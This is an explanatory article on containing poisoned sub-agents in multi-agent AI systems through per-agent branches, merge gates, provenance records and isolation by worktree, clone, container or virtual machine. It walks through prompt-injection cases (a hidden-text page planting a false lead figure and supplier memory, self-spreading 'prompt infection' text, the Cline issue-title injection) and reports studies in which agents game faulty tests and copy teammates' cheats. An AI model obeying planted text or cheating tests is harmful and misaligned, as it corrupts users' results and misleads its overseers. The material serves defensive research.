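# Isolating and merging agent workspaces to contain poisoned sub-agents

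## Sub-agents, shared workspaces and the branch-and-merge pattern

An AI agent is a language model that plans a step, carries it out with software tools such as a browser or code editor, observes the result and repeats. Many agents now work in groups. An *orchestrator*, which may itself be an agent or an ordinary program, divides a task, starts other agents, called *sub-agents*, to do the parts, and collects their results. Sub-agents often read and write the same files, data and memory, so one that an attacker has manipulated, or that has made a mistake, can spoil the whole group's work. Branch isolation defends against this by giving each sub-agent its own copy of the shared material and merging its changes only after a set of checks.

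### What sub-agents share

Anthropic's engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a typical arrangement. A lead agent receives a question, plans the research and saves the plan to a memory store, because the system cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It then starts several sub-agents, each with its own research task, which search the web in parallel and return their findings. The lead agent combines these, starts more sub-agents if it needs them, and then passes everything to another agent that matches claims to sources. On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, the group beat a single agent by 90.2%, but multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens as a chat.

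Sub-agents in that design affect one another only through the lead agent. Other designs couple them more tightly. An ordinary sub-agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has its own context, tools and permissions and returns only a summary, but the tool also offers experimental "agent teams", whose members message each other directly and can share a task list. Team members don't get separate copies of the files, so Anthropic advises users to assign each member different files. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents working on one codebase produced a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions.

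The *shared workspace* is all the files, tables, memory and messages that several agents can read or write. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, counts any channel through which one agent affects another as a link between them, and a common file system qualifies. Two agents that never exchange a message are still linked if one reads what the other saved.

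### How a sub-agent becomes poisoned

A *poisoned sub-agent* is one whose output is corrupt, whatever the cause. A false figure in a shared file does the same damage whether an attacker put it there or a model hallucinated it.

The best-known cause is *prompt injection*, in which someone plants text where an agent will read it, worded so that the agent obeys it as an instruction. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys such attacks through web pages, emails, documents and tool output. A compromised tool can also inject instructions before the agent calls it, because the model reads the tool's description when choosing which tool to use.

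In *data poisoning*, an attacker places false or harmful content in data, files or memory, without needing to include any instructions. An agent that reasons correctly from this content still reaches the wrong answer. Jing and colleagues note that the effect can persist across later sessions unless someone finds and repairs the corrupted store.

Errors can also spread through a shared workspace without an attacker. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file whose name made it look like an export of the list. Every agent that came across the file then treated it as proof that the list was real,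 so the error spread from agent to agent without any message. Each of the four searched for more than eight hours over four days, while humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. Researchers have studied experimentally how readily such errors spread.

### Commit, branch, merge and conflict

The defence's terms come from version control, the software programmers use to track changes, and mainly from Git. A *commit* is a saved snapshot of a set of files, with a pointer to the previous snapshot. A *branch* is a separate line of work that starts from a copy of the shared state. Changes made on the branch don't affect the shared state until a *merge* adds them to it.

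Suppose the shared state holds a ten-line file about a town. Line 1 gives the population as 50,000, and line 10 leaves the library budget blank. Agent A starts a branch, corrects the population to 60,000 and commits. Agent B starts a branch from the same snapshot and fills in line 10 with "5 million, or 100 per resident". Neither sees the other's edit. When both branches merge, Git combines the edits automatically because they changed different parts of the file. If B had also changed the population to 55,000, Git would have found two versions of line 1 and stopped. This is called a *conflict*, and a person or an agent has to resolve it before the merge can continue.

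The merge that raised no conflict is the more worrying one. Five million divided among 60,000 residents is about 83 each, so the merged file contradicts itself, even though each agent calculated correctly from the figures it could see. Git raised no conflict because it compares lines of text, not their meaning.

Conflicts can also help stop two agents from taking the same task. According to course slides from UT Austin that reconstruct how the agents in Carlini's experiment divided up the work, an agent claims a task by committing a small file with its name in it, and a second agent that tries to claim the same task gets a conflict and tries again.

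Agents that share a working directory interfere with each other even when none of them is poisoned. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes one agent overwriting a file another is editing, and tests failing for reasons unrelated to the feature being developed. The usual remedy is a Git *worktree*, which Anthropic describes as a separate working directory with its own files and branch that shares the main repository's history. A worktree separates file edits, but an agent can usually access much more than files.

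An agent's memory can be branched too if it is stored in the repository. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), which used many parallel agents to prove properties of an operating-system kernel, kept the agents' memory in the repository rather than in local files on each machine. Data tables can be branched in the same way, but only with special software.

### A report, three sub-agents and a planted page

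Suppose a company asks an orchestrator for a report on which of three water filters to buy. One sub-agent researches, one writes and one tests the draft for errors. One of the pages the researcher opens was planted by the maker of the Alder filter. It contains white text on a white background instructing any AI reader to report that the Alder removes 99% of lead, and to record in the team's memory that Alder is an approved supplier.

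In a single shared workspace, nothing stops the attack. The researcher saves the false figure in the notes and the false line in memory. The writer copies the figure into the draft. The tester compares the draft with the notes, finds that they agree and passes the draft. A month later, an agent on an unrelated purchasing task reads the memory and orders from Alder.

With branches, the same page leads to a different sequence.

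1. The orchestrator notes the current commit of the shared workspace and opens a branch from it for the researcher.
2. The researcher reads the page and obeys it. The false figure and the false memory line now exist, but only on the researcher's branch.
3. The software around the researcher writes a *provenance* record, which states who or what produced the work, when and from which inputs. Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, list what such a record should hold for one attempt at a task: the task, the branch, the starting revision, the commands, the tests and the final revision. Here it also lists every page the researcher opened.
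4. The branch reaches the *merge gate*, the set of conditions it must meet before it may merge. Is the record complete? Has an identified party signed a statement, an *attestation*, that this agent is what it appears to be? May text that came from the open web enter the team's memory? (This is a *clearance check*, which compares the *trust label* on a contribution with its destination.) And is the work correct? A *verifier*, which can be a test, a program, an agent or a person, looks up the lead figure in the certifier's public register.
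5. If any condition fails, the orchestrator discards the branch and starts a new researcher from the original commit. If all hold, it merges the branch, and only then opens one for the writer.

A discarded branch is never merged, but it does not have to be deleted. Perry and colleagues warn that deleting the workspace and trying again destroys the evidence of why the attempt failed. The writer and the tester go through the same steps, because the tester reads the draft and can pick up any poisoned content in it.

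The order in step 5 matters because a writer that began from the researcher's unmerged notes would take in the poison before the gate had checked them. *MechMath Agent Team* (Cao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for mathematical research that follows this order. Each sub-agent can write only in its own directory, and its output reaches other agents only after validation and the orchestrator's approval. The orchestrator does not read the files it passes along, so its approval is only as reliable as the validation.

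A system can give a separate branch to each sub-agent or to each task. *Glite ARF* (2026), a framework for running research with coding agents, is close to the case above, with sub-agents for research, planning, implementation, analysis and reporting working in a chain. But it gives a branch to each task, and up to twelve tasks have run in parallel. This protects tasks from one another, but within a task, a poisoned research sub-agent would share a branch with the planner that reads its findings, and only the checks between stages would separate them.

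### Isolation, detection and containment

*Isolation* limits what an agent can touch. *Detection* means noticing that an agent or its work is bad. *Containment* means limiting the harm when the work is bad and nobody has noticed.

In the filter case, the branch provides isolation and the lookup in the certifier's register provides detection. Suppose the register has no entry for the Alder and the verifier lets the figure through, so the report is wrong. The gate can still provide containment by keeping all web-derived text, true or false, out of memory. Next month's purchasing agent is then safe even if nobody spots the attack.

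*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon and designed for containment from the start. Each agent runs on its own Git branches, with permissions no wider than those of the agent that started it. The threat model assumes that the model does whatever the planted text instructs, so the design relies on permissions to limit what it can do. In one example, an agent that sorts bug reports must learn whether a web page describes a certain fault. A small program gives the page to a fresh sub-agent that has no project files or network access. The program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" in return, and turns any other reply into "unclear". The page can therefore pass at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence per call to the agent that acts, provided the timing and failures of the call reveal nothing more.

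Eisenach and colleagues point out that a "no" answer can still be wrong. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) describe a system that has disposable child branches read untrusted content. They accept the same limit, since a malicious child can still return a value that is permitted but false.

Limiting a research sub-agent to three words of output would be very safe, but it would make the sub-agent useless to anyone writing a report. Its notes have to run to pages, which can contain many falsehoods. While the notes stay on the branch, isolation contains those falsehoods even if nobody detects them. Merging ends that protection for whatever is merged, and other agents then depend on the gate having caught the falsehoods, on any rules that still limit where the material may go, or on a later clean-up. The branch-and-merge pattern relies on isolation between agents and on recovering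 persistent state after an attack, both of which Jing and colleagues find have been studied less systematically than attacks through users and outside content.

### What the pattern borrows

Very little of this is new. The pull request comes from code review, where a programmer proposes a branch and someone else decides whether it merges. The transaction comes from databases, and is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco, 2025) compares agents' data branches with the way databases keep several versions of a record, so that readers see a consistent one while writers work on the next. Transactions guard against half-finished work, but they don't check whether an entry is true.

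Detecting falsehoods requires a test of the content itself. In *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, Tagliabue and Greco (2025) base their test on proof-carrying code, a 1990s scheme in which the untrusted producer of a program supplies evidence that the recipient can check. Their verifier is a function that takes a branch and returns yes or no, so a data engineer needs to trust only the verifier, not the agent that repaired a data pipeline.

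The trust labels come from information-flow security, which tags data with who may read it and how far to trust it. When two pieces of data mix, the result takes the stricter limit on who may read it and the lower of the two trust levels.

### The containment argument

The case for the pattern comes down to five premises.

1. Everything the sub-agent can affect lies on its branch. An email the researcher sent to Alder's sales office would not.
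2. The record of who made the branch, and from what, is true. If the researcher wrote its own record, the planted page could dictate that as well.
3. The merge gate catches harmful contributions. A register can settle a figure for lead, but there is no register for a slanted summary.
4. Branches that pass separately are safe together. The town's population and its library budget each looked fine alone.
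5. The operator can remove whatever slips through. By the time anyone notices, the writer may have built three chapters on the false figure.

If all five hold, one poisoned sub-agent cannot do lasting harm to the rest.

Premise 3 cannot mean that the gate catches everything, because premise 5 would then be unnecessary. Tagliabue and Greco claim only that agents are no more able than humans to slip silent bugs into production. The gate and the clean-up compensate for each other's weaknesses, so a system with fast, complete removal could use a more lenient gate.

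Premises 1 and 2 have no such protection. The gate inspects the branch and the clean-up follows the record, so both will miss an effect that appears in neither. Containment therefore depends heavily on the *trusted base*, the components that must work correctly for it to hold, such as the gate and the software that keeps branches apart. Every system has a trusted base. Eisenach and colleagues prove many of their system's checks mathematically, but they still have to trust a compiler, the Linux kernel, Git, the model provider's interface and the human who grants the first permissions.

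The conclusion also covers only *one* poisoned sub-agent. If the tester opens the Alder page to check the researcher's source, there are two.

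## How one bad contribution spreads among agents

A poisoned sub-agent can poison another agent that adopts something it wrote. In the water-filter example, the researcher's notes might contain an instruction that the writer obeys and copies into the draft, where the tester finds it and obeys it too. The notes might instead contain only the false figure for lead, which the writer repeats. Or they might show that the researcher skipped the lookup in the certifier's register without consequence, and the writer might then skip a check of its own. A merge gate that stops copied instructions can still let through falsehoods and bad habits.

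### Instructions that copy themselves

An injected instruction normally affects only the agent that reads it. A self-copying instruction also includes a command to reproduce the whole text in the agent's output, so every agent that obeys exposes the next one.

Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed this in *Prompt Infection* with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which newer models have long since replaced. They arranged agents in a line. The first read an email, a PDF or a web page containing the planted text, and the others (a strategist, a summariser, an editor and a writer) worked on what reached them. Across 360 pairings of a user's request with an attack, they compared an instruction that copied itself with one that got the first agent to relay an order to the second. When all agents could see the full message history, self-copying raised the success rate by 14% with GPT-4o and roughly tripled it with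 GPT-3.5. When each agent could see only part of the history, the self-copying attack succeeded about 20% less often, because a single agent that failed to pass the text on could stop it, and the simpler attack rarely got past two agents.

In a second experiment, 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents in a simulated town talked in random pairs, and one of them started with the instruction. It reached everyone in about 5 turns with 10 agents and about 11 turns with 50. The number of corrupted agents followed a logistic curve, which climbs almost exponentially at first and flattens as uncorrupted agents run out. The instruction spread this way only because its text also caused the agents' memory system to rank it as highly important. When the text didn't do this, agents stopped recalling the instruction and it stopped spreading after three turns.

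*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies assistants that belong to different people and are connected only by the files those people share. The assistants never exchange messages or share a memory. To spread, the planted text must enter one assistant's memory, reappear in an unrelated file that the assistant writes later, and enter the memory of another assistant that reads that file. The researchers simulated 36 workflows with 3 to 12 assistants each and ran every workflow twice on each of four models. They tuned the text to each model on separate practice workflows, then left it unchanged. A service the attacker controlled repaired the text whenever an assistant sent the service a new file.

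| Model | Assistants that took up the planted goal | Runs that reached a second assistant in a chain | Runs that reached a fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% |

Between 69% and 100% of clean assistants that read one contaminated file took up the goal, depending on the model. But only 18% to 55% of their reads were of such files, which limited the spread. Contaminated files also kept corrupting readers long after an assistant had written them. In a larger simulation with 30 assistants, a single file directly corrupted 14 readers over 41 time steps, and 22 of the 30 infections descended from it. Wiping an assistant's memory would not have ended that outbreak, because the next contaminated file could restart it.

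These figures depend a good deal on the repair service. In a test without it on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one file corrupted 21% of assistants, and 30% of runs reached a second assistant. Assistants that held the text in memory left it out of about a third of the files they wrote at the first step of a chain, and about two-thirds at the next two steps. A sub-agent with no outside network access could not call the service, so ordinary isolation would make the attack much weaker.

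Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, found agents harder to sway. They used an evolutionary search to find persuasive wordings, then gave one of six coding agents an ideology and a drive to spread it by private message. They counted another agent as converted if it clearly advocated the ideology in its own memory file. Devotion to whales spread among agents running either Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. Belief in AI supremacy spread among Gemini 3 Flash agents, but agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted it. Few agents converted when the first could message only one other. A short warning in the agents' standing instructions made them almost completely immune. The researchers call the risk real but currently limited.

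How long the spread stays limited may depend on how hard attackers try. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, finding a text that worked cost $1.71 in calls to the target model for GPT-OSS-120B and $198.58 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after spending $58.97, when about a fifth of runs were reaching a second assistant. The hundredfold increase in cost from GPT-OSS-120B to Luna is progress, but $200 won't deter a serious attacker.

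### False statements that come to look agreed

A false statement can spread without any instruction to pass it on. Agents build on earlier output, and each one that repeats a claim makes it look better supported to the next. Agents in the AI Village misled themselves this way and spent days hunting for a contact list that did not exist.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how far one bad contribution spreads in six popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems. Each team had three or four agents, with roles such as architect, engineer and reviewer. One agent's standing instructions included a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. The researchers counted the agents that repeated the notice or relied on it, excluding any that rejected it. In five frameworks every agent did so, and in the sixth, LangChain, 89% did on average. Having a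 reviewer on the team did not reliably stop the spread.

Those figures come from a setup that favors the falsehood, because agents have good reason to trust their standing instructions. When Xie and colleagues stated a false claim plainly in an ordinary message, it hardly ever reached the final result. The main exception was the MetaGPT framework on mathematical problems, where the claim got through in 47% of runs. When they presented the claim as company policy or as an urgent security fix, it got through in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI. The claim's success therefore depended mostly on apparent authority. Merging gives a contribution some of the same authority, because agents treat the shared workspace as settled. A falsehood that gets past the gate may therefore spread more easily than it would have in a workspace with no gate.

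Where the falsehood starts also matters. In LangGraph and CrewAI, a supervisor hands work to the other agents and collects the results. A falsehood that began with the supervisor reached every agent, while one that began with an ordinary worker reached only 10% of agents in LangGraph and 16% in CrewAI. This is reassuring about a single poisoned sub-agent, but only until its work is merged into a file that every agent reads. After that, the falsehood can spread as widely as one that began with the supervisor.

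The later a correction comes, the more contaminated output there is to clean up. There had been one contaminated round of output before a correction at the second step, and nearly four before a correction at the sixth. This measure counts only contamination before the correction, so it doesn't show that agents resist being corrected.

Xie and colleagues also built a defence that splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. On its strictest setting, it looks up every uncertain claim and returns false ones to the sender. That setting kept the final result free of the falsehood in 94% of runs, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own output. When the researchers left all the checking in place but switched off the step that blocks or returns bad claims, only 3% of runs ended clean, about the same as the 2% with no defence. A merge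 gate that flags a bad branch but still merges it would probably do no better.

### Cheating that agents imitate

*Reward hacking* means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how it spreads, with 20,111 agents, most of them running gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid preregistered all 17, fixing the design and analysis in advance.

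Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. Each agent worked in a private copy of the task, but most could also open a shared record of the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round. Code that passed the visible tests was automatically labeled as accepted, and all other code as rejected.

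When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The private copies gave no protection because the cheat spread between agents through the record.

Cheating also began without an attacker. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and were not given it.

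To test how far cheating spreads from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. That comparison is observational, so the experiments with a planted record are better evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating.

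The habit of cheating depended heavily on what an agent remembered. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started from an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. This favours starting a new sub-agent for each task, though memory inherited from its parent can undo the benefit.

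Models differ, but not consistently enough for an operator to simply pick a safe one. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite ranking of developers, with different cheats and earlier models. In that study, small open models were trained to cheat an automatic grader, and other agents were then shown those models' passing code as reference material. With ten examples from one such teammate, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%.

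Hu and colleagues also removed the original cheat from the group and let the later agents learn only from one another. Across the full set of tasks, the share of cheats gradually fell as honest solutions accumulated. On hard tasks, where few honest solutions passed, cheating persisted in several of the models. In one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, cheating increased, and the justifications for it in the code became more frequent and more persuasive.

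Vaid's most important result for a merge gate is that agents still copy cheats that a reviewer has rejected. An AI reviewer read each submission and let through only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agents then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", and 59 of 172 cheated anyway. In another experiment, a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows other agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but later agents can still see the method.

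A gate should therefore hide rejected branches from other agents as well as keep them out of the shared state. Vaid leaves it to future research whether removing a rejected cheat stops the spread, but the 4% cheating rate among agents that saw only honest work suggests that it would help. Hiding honest failures may help too, since 14% of agents cheated when they could see six teammates' failed but honest attempts, and none did when the record was empty. Perry and colleagues' advice to preserve failed attempts as evidence still applies, provided the attempts are stored where working agents cannot read them.

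The timing of warnings also matters. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% did if the record had already marked it as accepted. A sub-agent that notices a problem with a branch needs a way to object before the merge.

### A simple model of spread

Suppose *k* agents read each merged contribution, and a bad one corrupts each reader with probability *p*. Each corrupted reader then produces one bad contribution. Without a gate, one bad contribution leads to *kp* more on average. If *k* = 6 and *p* = 0.5, the next three generations contain an average of 3, 9 and 27 bad contributions.

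If a gate misses a share *m* of bad contributions, the three corrupted readers still produce three bad contributions, but only 3*m* of them merge. The multiplier becomes *mkp*, which is 0.6 for *m* = 0.2. The next two generations average 0.36 and about 0.22 bad merges, so the spread tends to die out. It still does some harm, because the first bad merge leads to 1.5 more in total on average, and those 2.5 merges corrupt 7.5 sub-agents.

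The gate only has to keep *mkp* below 1, which here means missing fewer than one bad contribution in three. If twelve agents read each contribution instead of six, the limit falls to one in six. *Share-Borne AI Virus* ran simulations of 30 assistants with no gate, in which each assistant corrupted early on went on to corrupt an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, depending on the model. If the assumptions behind *mkp* held there, a gate that missed just under half of the bad files would have been good enough.

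Several of those assumptions are doubtful, including the assumption that agents read only merged work. Suppose that agents can also see rejected work, and that each copies it with probability 0.34, the rate at which agents cheated after Vaid's reviewer had rejected the cheat. The multiplier is then 6 × (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.34), or about 2.2, so the spread grows again even though the gate is as accurate as before.

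Another is that *p* stays the same however many bad contributions an agent has seen. In Vaid's experiments, 58% of agents running gpt-5.6-terra cheated when they could see one accepted cheat, and 68% did when they could see three. Hu and colleagues found a larger rise in Qwen3-235B, from 9% with three reference solutions from a cheating teammate to 41% with ten. An agent reading a partly corrupt workspace is therefore more likely to cheat than a *p* measured in a clean workspace would predict.

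The number of readers also varies widely around the average. In the 30-assistant simulations, 53% of corrupted assistants corrupted no others, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the spread. A workspace with an average multiplier of 0.6 can contain a file with thirty readers, for which *mkp* is 3, so files with many readers need a stricter gate than the rest.

Finally, the model assumes that agents read each contribution for only one round, but new agents can keep reading a merged file until somebody removes it. Xie and colleagues give a related condition that allows for this, in which an error grows at first if *βρ* > *δ*. Here *β* is the chance per round that one agent's output corrupts a reader, and *δ* is the chance that a corrupted agent drops the error. *ρ*, the spectral radius of the network, measures how densely agents read one another. If every agent reads all the others, *ρ*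 is one less than the number of agents.

In their fit to a LangGraph team, the lightest setting of the message screen cut *β* from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of corrupted agents at the end of the run fell from 80% to 18%. The strictest setting cut *β* to 0.04 and the share to 4%. But the fitted *δ* was zero in both screened cases, so any *β* above zero still met the condition for growth. The screen slowed the error enough to limit its spread in a short run, but did not make it die out.

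### When the gate's misses are not independent

The most important assumption is that the gate's misses are independent, so that each bad contribution has the same 20% chance of getting through, regardless of whether earlier ones did. Suppose instead that the gate always catches four kinds of falsehood and never catches a fifth. If the five kinds are equally common, *m* still averages 0.2. But any bad contribution that has merged must be of the fifth kind. The contributions that descend from it will mostly repeat its falsehood, and the gate will miss every repetition. For that kind of falsehood, *m* is 1 and the multiplier is 3 again, the same as with no gate.

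So the same average can describe a gate under which every outbreak tends to die out, or one that blocks four attempts in five and does nothing to stop the fifth. An attacker who can try repeatedly will look for the kind of attempt that gets through.

The screening test in *Share-Borne AI Virus* shows a blind spot of this sort. A classifier checked lists of agents' memories for signs of prompt injection. In the main test, it flagged all 104 lists that carried the planted instructions and none of 104 ordinary ones. When the researchers removed the instructions and left only the false belief that came with them, it flagged one of five lists. That is a very small sample, but the problem is general because a false belief with no instruction attached looks like any other memory. A gate built on that classifier would work well against self-copying instructions but poorly against a false figure for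 lead, however many times the figure reached it.

Repeated checks also tend to miss the same errors when the verifier relies on the same material as the work it checks. A tester that compares the Alder draft with the researcher's notes will pass the false figure however often it repeats the comparison. Using the same model for the work and the review is less clearly a problem. Vaid's reviewer and workers all ran gpt-5.6-luna, and the reviewer still caught 171 of 172 cheats.

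The automatic check in those experiments failed far more completely. It accepted any code that passed the visible tests. One of those tests was wrong, so the check accepted every cheat that satisfied the faulty test and rejected every correct solution. Its errors also raised *p*, because agents were more likely to copy a cheat once it was labeled "accepted". Vaid recommends accepting code only if it also passes hidden tests, which agents cannot read and so cannot tailor their code to pass.

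## Separating files, permissions and inherited memory

A merge gate inspects only what is on a branch, so containment depends first on whether everything a sub-agent can affect is on that branch. For files and running programs, this depends on how the operator separates the agents. A Git worktree separates them least, because they still share one repository. A full clone gives each agent its own copy of the repository. A container gives an agent's programs their own view of the file system, and a virtual machine gives them, in effect, a separate computer.

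### Worktrees and colliding commits

Worktrees prevent accidents between agents that commit at the same time. Each working directory has its own *index*, a staging area for the next commit. Staging a changed file copies it into the index, and committing saves everything staged there. Two agents in the same directory share an index. If agent A stages its notes, agent B stages its draft, and A then commits, A's commit also contains B's draft, and B has nothing left to commit.

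Mikhalev (2026), in *Git Worktrees for Parallel AI Agents*, measured how often this happens. The test used two scripts instead of agents, because it takes thousands of attempts to see the rarer collisions. Each script repeatedly created, staged and committed a file in its own folder, retrying up to ten times if Git had locked the index. Mikhalev ran the test on 5 November 2026 and published the results on 2 December.

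| Two scripts sharing one index | 400 attempts, no pause | 400 attempts, 200 ms pause before committing | 2,000 attempts, no pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits made | 382 | 333 | 1,876 |
| Commits containing the other script's file | 19 | 333 | 125 |
| Attempts where the other script had already committed the file | 18 | 67 | 120 |
| Files that ended up in no commit | 0 | 0 | 4 |

When each script had its own worktree, all 2,800 attempts produced a commit and none of these errors occurred.

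With a pause of a fifth of a second, every commit contained the other script's file. An agent that stages a file in one tool call and commits it in the next will usually take longer than that, so the middle column is probably the better guide to how agents would behave.

These mix-ups also damage the record of who did what. Git records one author for each commit. In the water-filter example, the writer could commit the researcher's false figure for lead under its own name, and anyone tracing the figure later would start with the wrong agent. In the longest run, seven commits carried the other script's description of the change.

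### What a worktree leaves in common

A worktree gives much less protection against an agent that misbehaves. According to Git's manual, a new worktree shares everything with the main repository except a few files, such as the index and the record of which branch it is on. *Git worktrees are not an isolation boundary for coding agents* (Chaplinsky, 2026) lists the stored history, the branch names, the stash (where Git sets unfinished changes aside), the repository's settings and its hooks among what is shared.

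*Hooks* are scripts that Git runs automatically at certain moments, such as just before a commit. All worktrees of a repository normally use the same hooks, so an agent that changes one from its own worktree changes what runs on the user's machine the next time the user commits in the main repository. An agent can also change the shared settings to put a different name on the user's commits, or pick up work that another agent has stashed. Chaplinsky demonstrated all three with ordinary Git commands. The post appears on a tool maker's blog, but Git's manual supports its central point.

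None of these effects involves a merge, so the gate can't stop them. Git can keep separate settings for each worktree, but this option is off by default, and Chaplinsky found that an ordinary command to change a setting still writes to the shared file. An agent has to specify the separate file, so the option doesn't protect against a malicious agent.

Some coding tools add their own checks. According to Anthropic's documentation, while an agent is working in a worktree, Claude Code blocks edits to files in the main working directory, commands that run there, commands that point Git there, and commands whose effect on Git is too complex for it to analyze. But the checks don't track which files a shell command writes, so a command that copies a file into the main directory without using Git can still succeed unless the user's permission or sandbox settings stop it.

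Permission approvals also carry over between worktrees. If a user tells Claude Code in one worktree to stop asking about a certain command, Claude Code saves the approval in the main directory and normally applies it in every other worktree of the repository. The approval remains after the worktree is removed, so if an orchestrator discards a poisoned branch, any permission the agent persuaded the user to grant stays in effect.

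### Clones, containers and virtual machines

A full clone has its own hooks, settings and stash, so it avoids the problems Chaplinsky demonstrated. Chaplinsky also measured the overhead of a properly isolated clone and found it no higher than a worktree's, so there is little reason to prefer a worktree for an agent that reads untrusted material.

But programs in a clone still normally run under the same user account on the same machine. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this exposes secrets in the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Programs often receive passwords and access keys as environment variables, which are settings passed to them when they start. In all three products, one process could read the environment variables of another that belonged to the same user. When asked for such a secret, Codex CLI revealed it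 in all five runs and Claude Code in all but one. Gemini CLI masked it every time, but nothing outside the model enforced this.

A container narrows this access. The *kernel*, the core of the operating system, lets programs in a container see only their own files and processes, and it can give them a separate network connection. But containers on a machine normally share one kernel, so a flaw in it can let a program escape. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware, so a program must also break the simulation software to escape.

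Putting a worktree inside a container can undo much of the container's benefit. The worktree needs the main repository's administrative directory, which the operator has to make available inside the container. If the agent can write to that directory, it can change hooks that later run outside the container. Chaplinsky therefore recommends a clone. The table shows what a sub-agent typically shares with the main workspace unless the operator takes further steps, and its last two columns are for setups that use a clone.

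| | Worktree | Full clone | Container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository settings and hooks | Shared | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| Package and build caches | Shared | Mostly shared | Local caches separate, remote ones shared | Local caches separate, remote ones shared |
| Databases | Shared | Shared | Any it can reach and log in to | Any it can reach and log in to |
| Credentials | Shared | Shared | Those the operator supplies | Those the operator supplies |
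| Network | Shared | Shared | Own connection, usually open to the outside | Own connection, usually open to the outside |
| Operating-system kernel | Shared | Shared | Shared | Separate |

A virtual machine differs from a container only in the last row. That row matters for an agent running hostile code that exploits a flaw in the kernel. A sub-agent that obeys a planted page has easier options, because it can use whatever credentials and connections it already has. A virtual machine with the password to the company's live database protects that database no better than a worktree does. (Some databases can branch their own tables, which deals with this row separately.)

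Operators often give agents credentials for convenience. A new worktree contains only files that Git tracks, so it usually lacks the files that hold passwords and keys. Programs may not run without them, so Claude Code lets users list files that it will copy into every new worktree. Anthropic's example copies two environment files and a file of secrets.

### The Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding agent. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, somebody without authorisation published version 2.3.0 of its command-line program on npm, a public registry of software packages. That date and time come from Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), and the security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), gives the same ones. Other dates connected with the incident belong to earlier events:

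- On 21 December 2025, Cline added an automated job in which Claude read and sorted incoming issues, the public reports that users file about bugs.
- On 1 January 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan privately reported a flaw in it.
- Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly release job failed in suspicious ways.
- On 9 February, Khan made the flaw public as adnanthekhan (2026), in *Clinejection*. Cline removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

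The job that sorted issues was partly isolated. It ran in a temporary environment and could read the repository and write to issues, but it could not change the code. However, anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. The job and the nightly release job also shared a build cache, which keeps packages from earlier runs so that later ones start faster.

Together these gave an attacker a path from an issue to a release. Text planted in an issue's title could get Claude to run the attacker's code, which could put altered packages in the cache. The release job would load and run those packages the next night, with access to the credentials for publishing Cline. Khan tested the first step on a copy of the repository, and Claude ran the planted command in every attempt.

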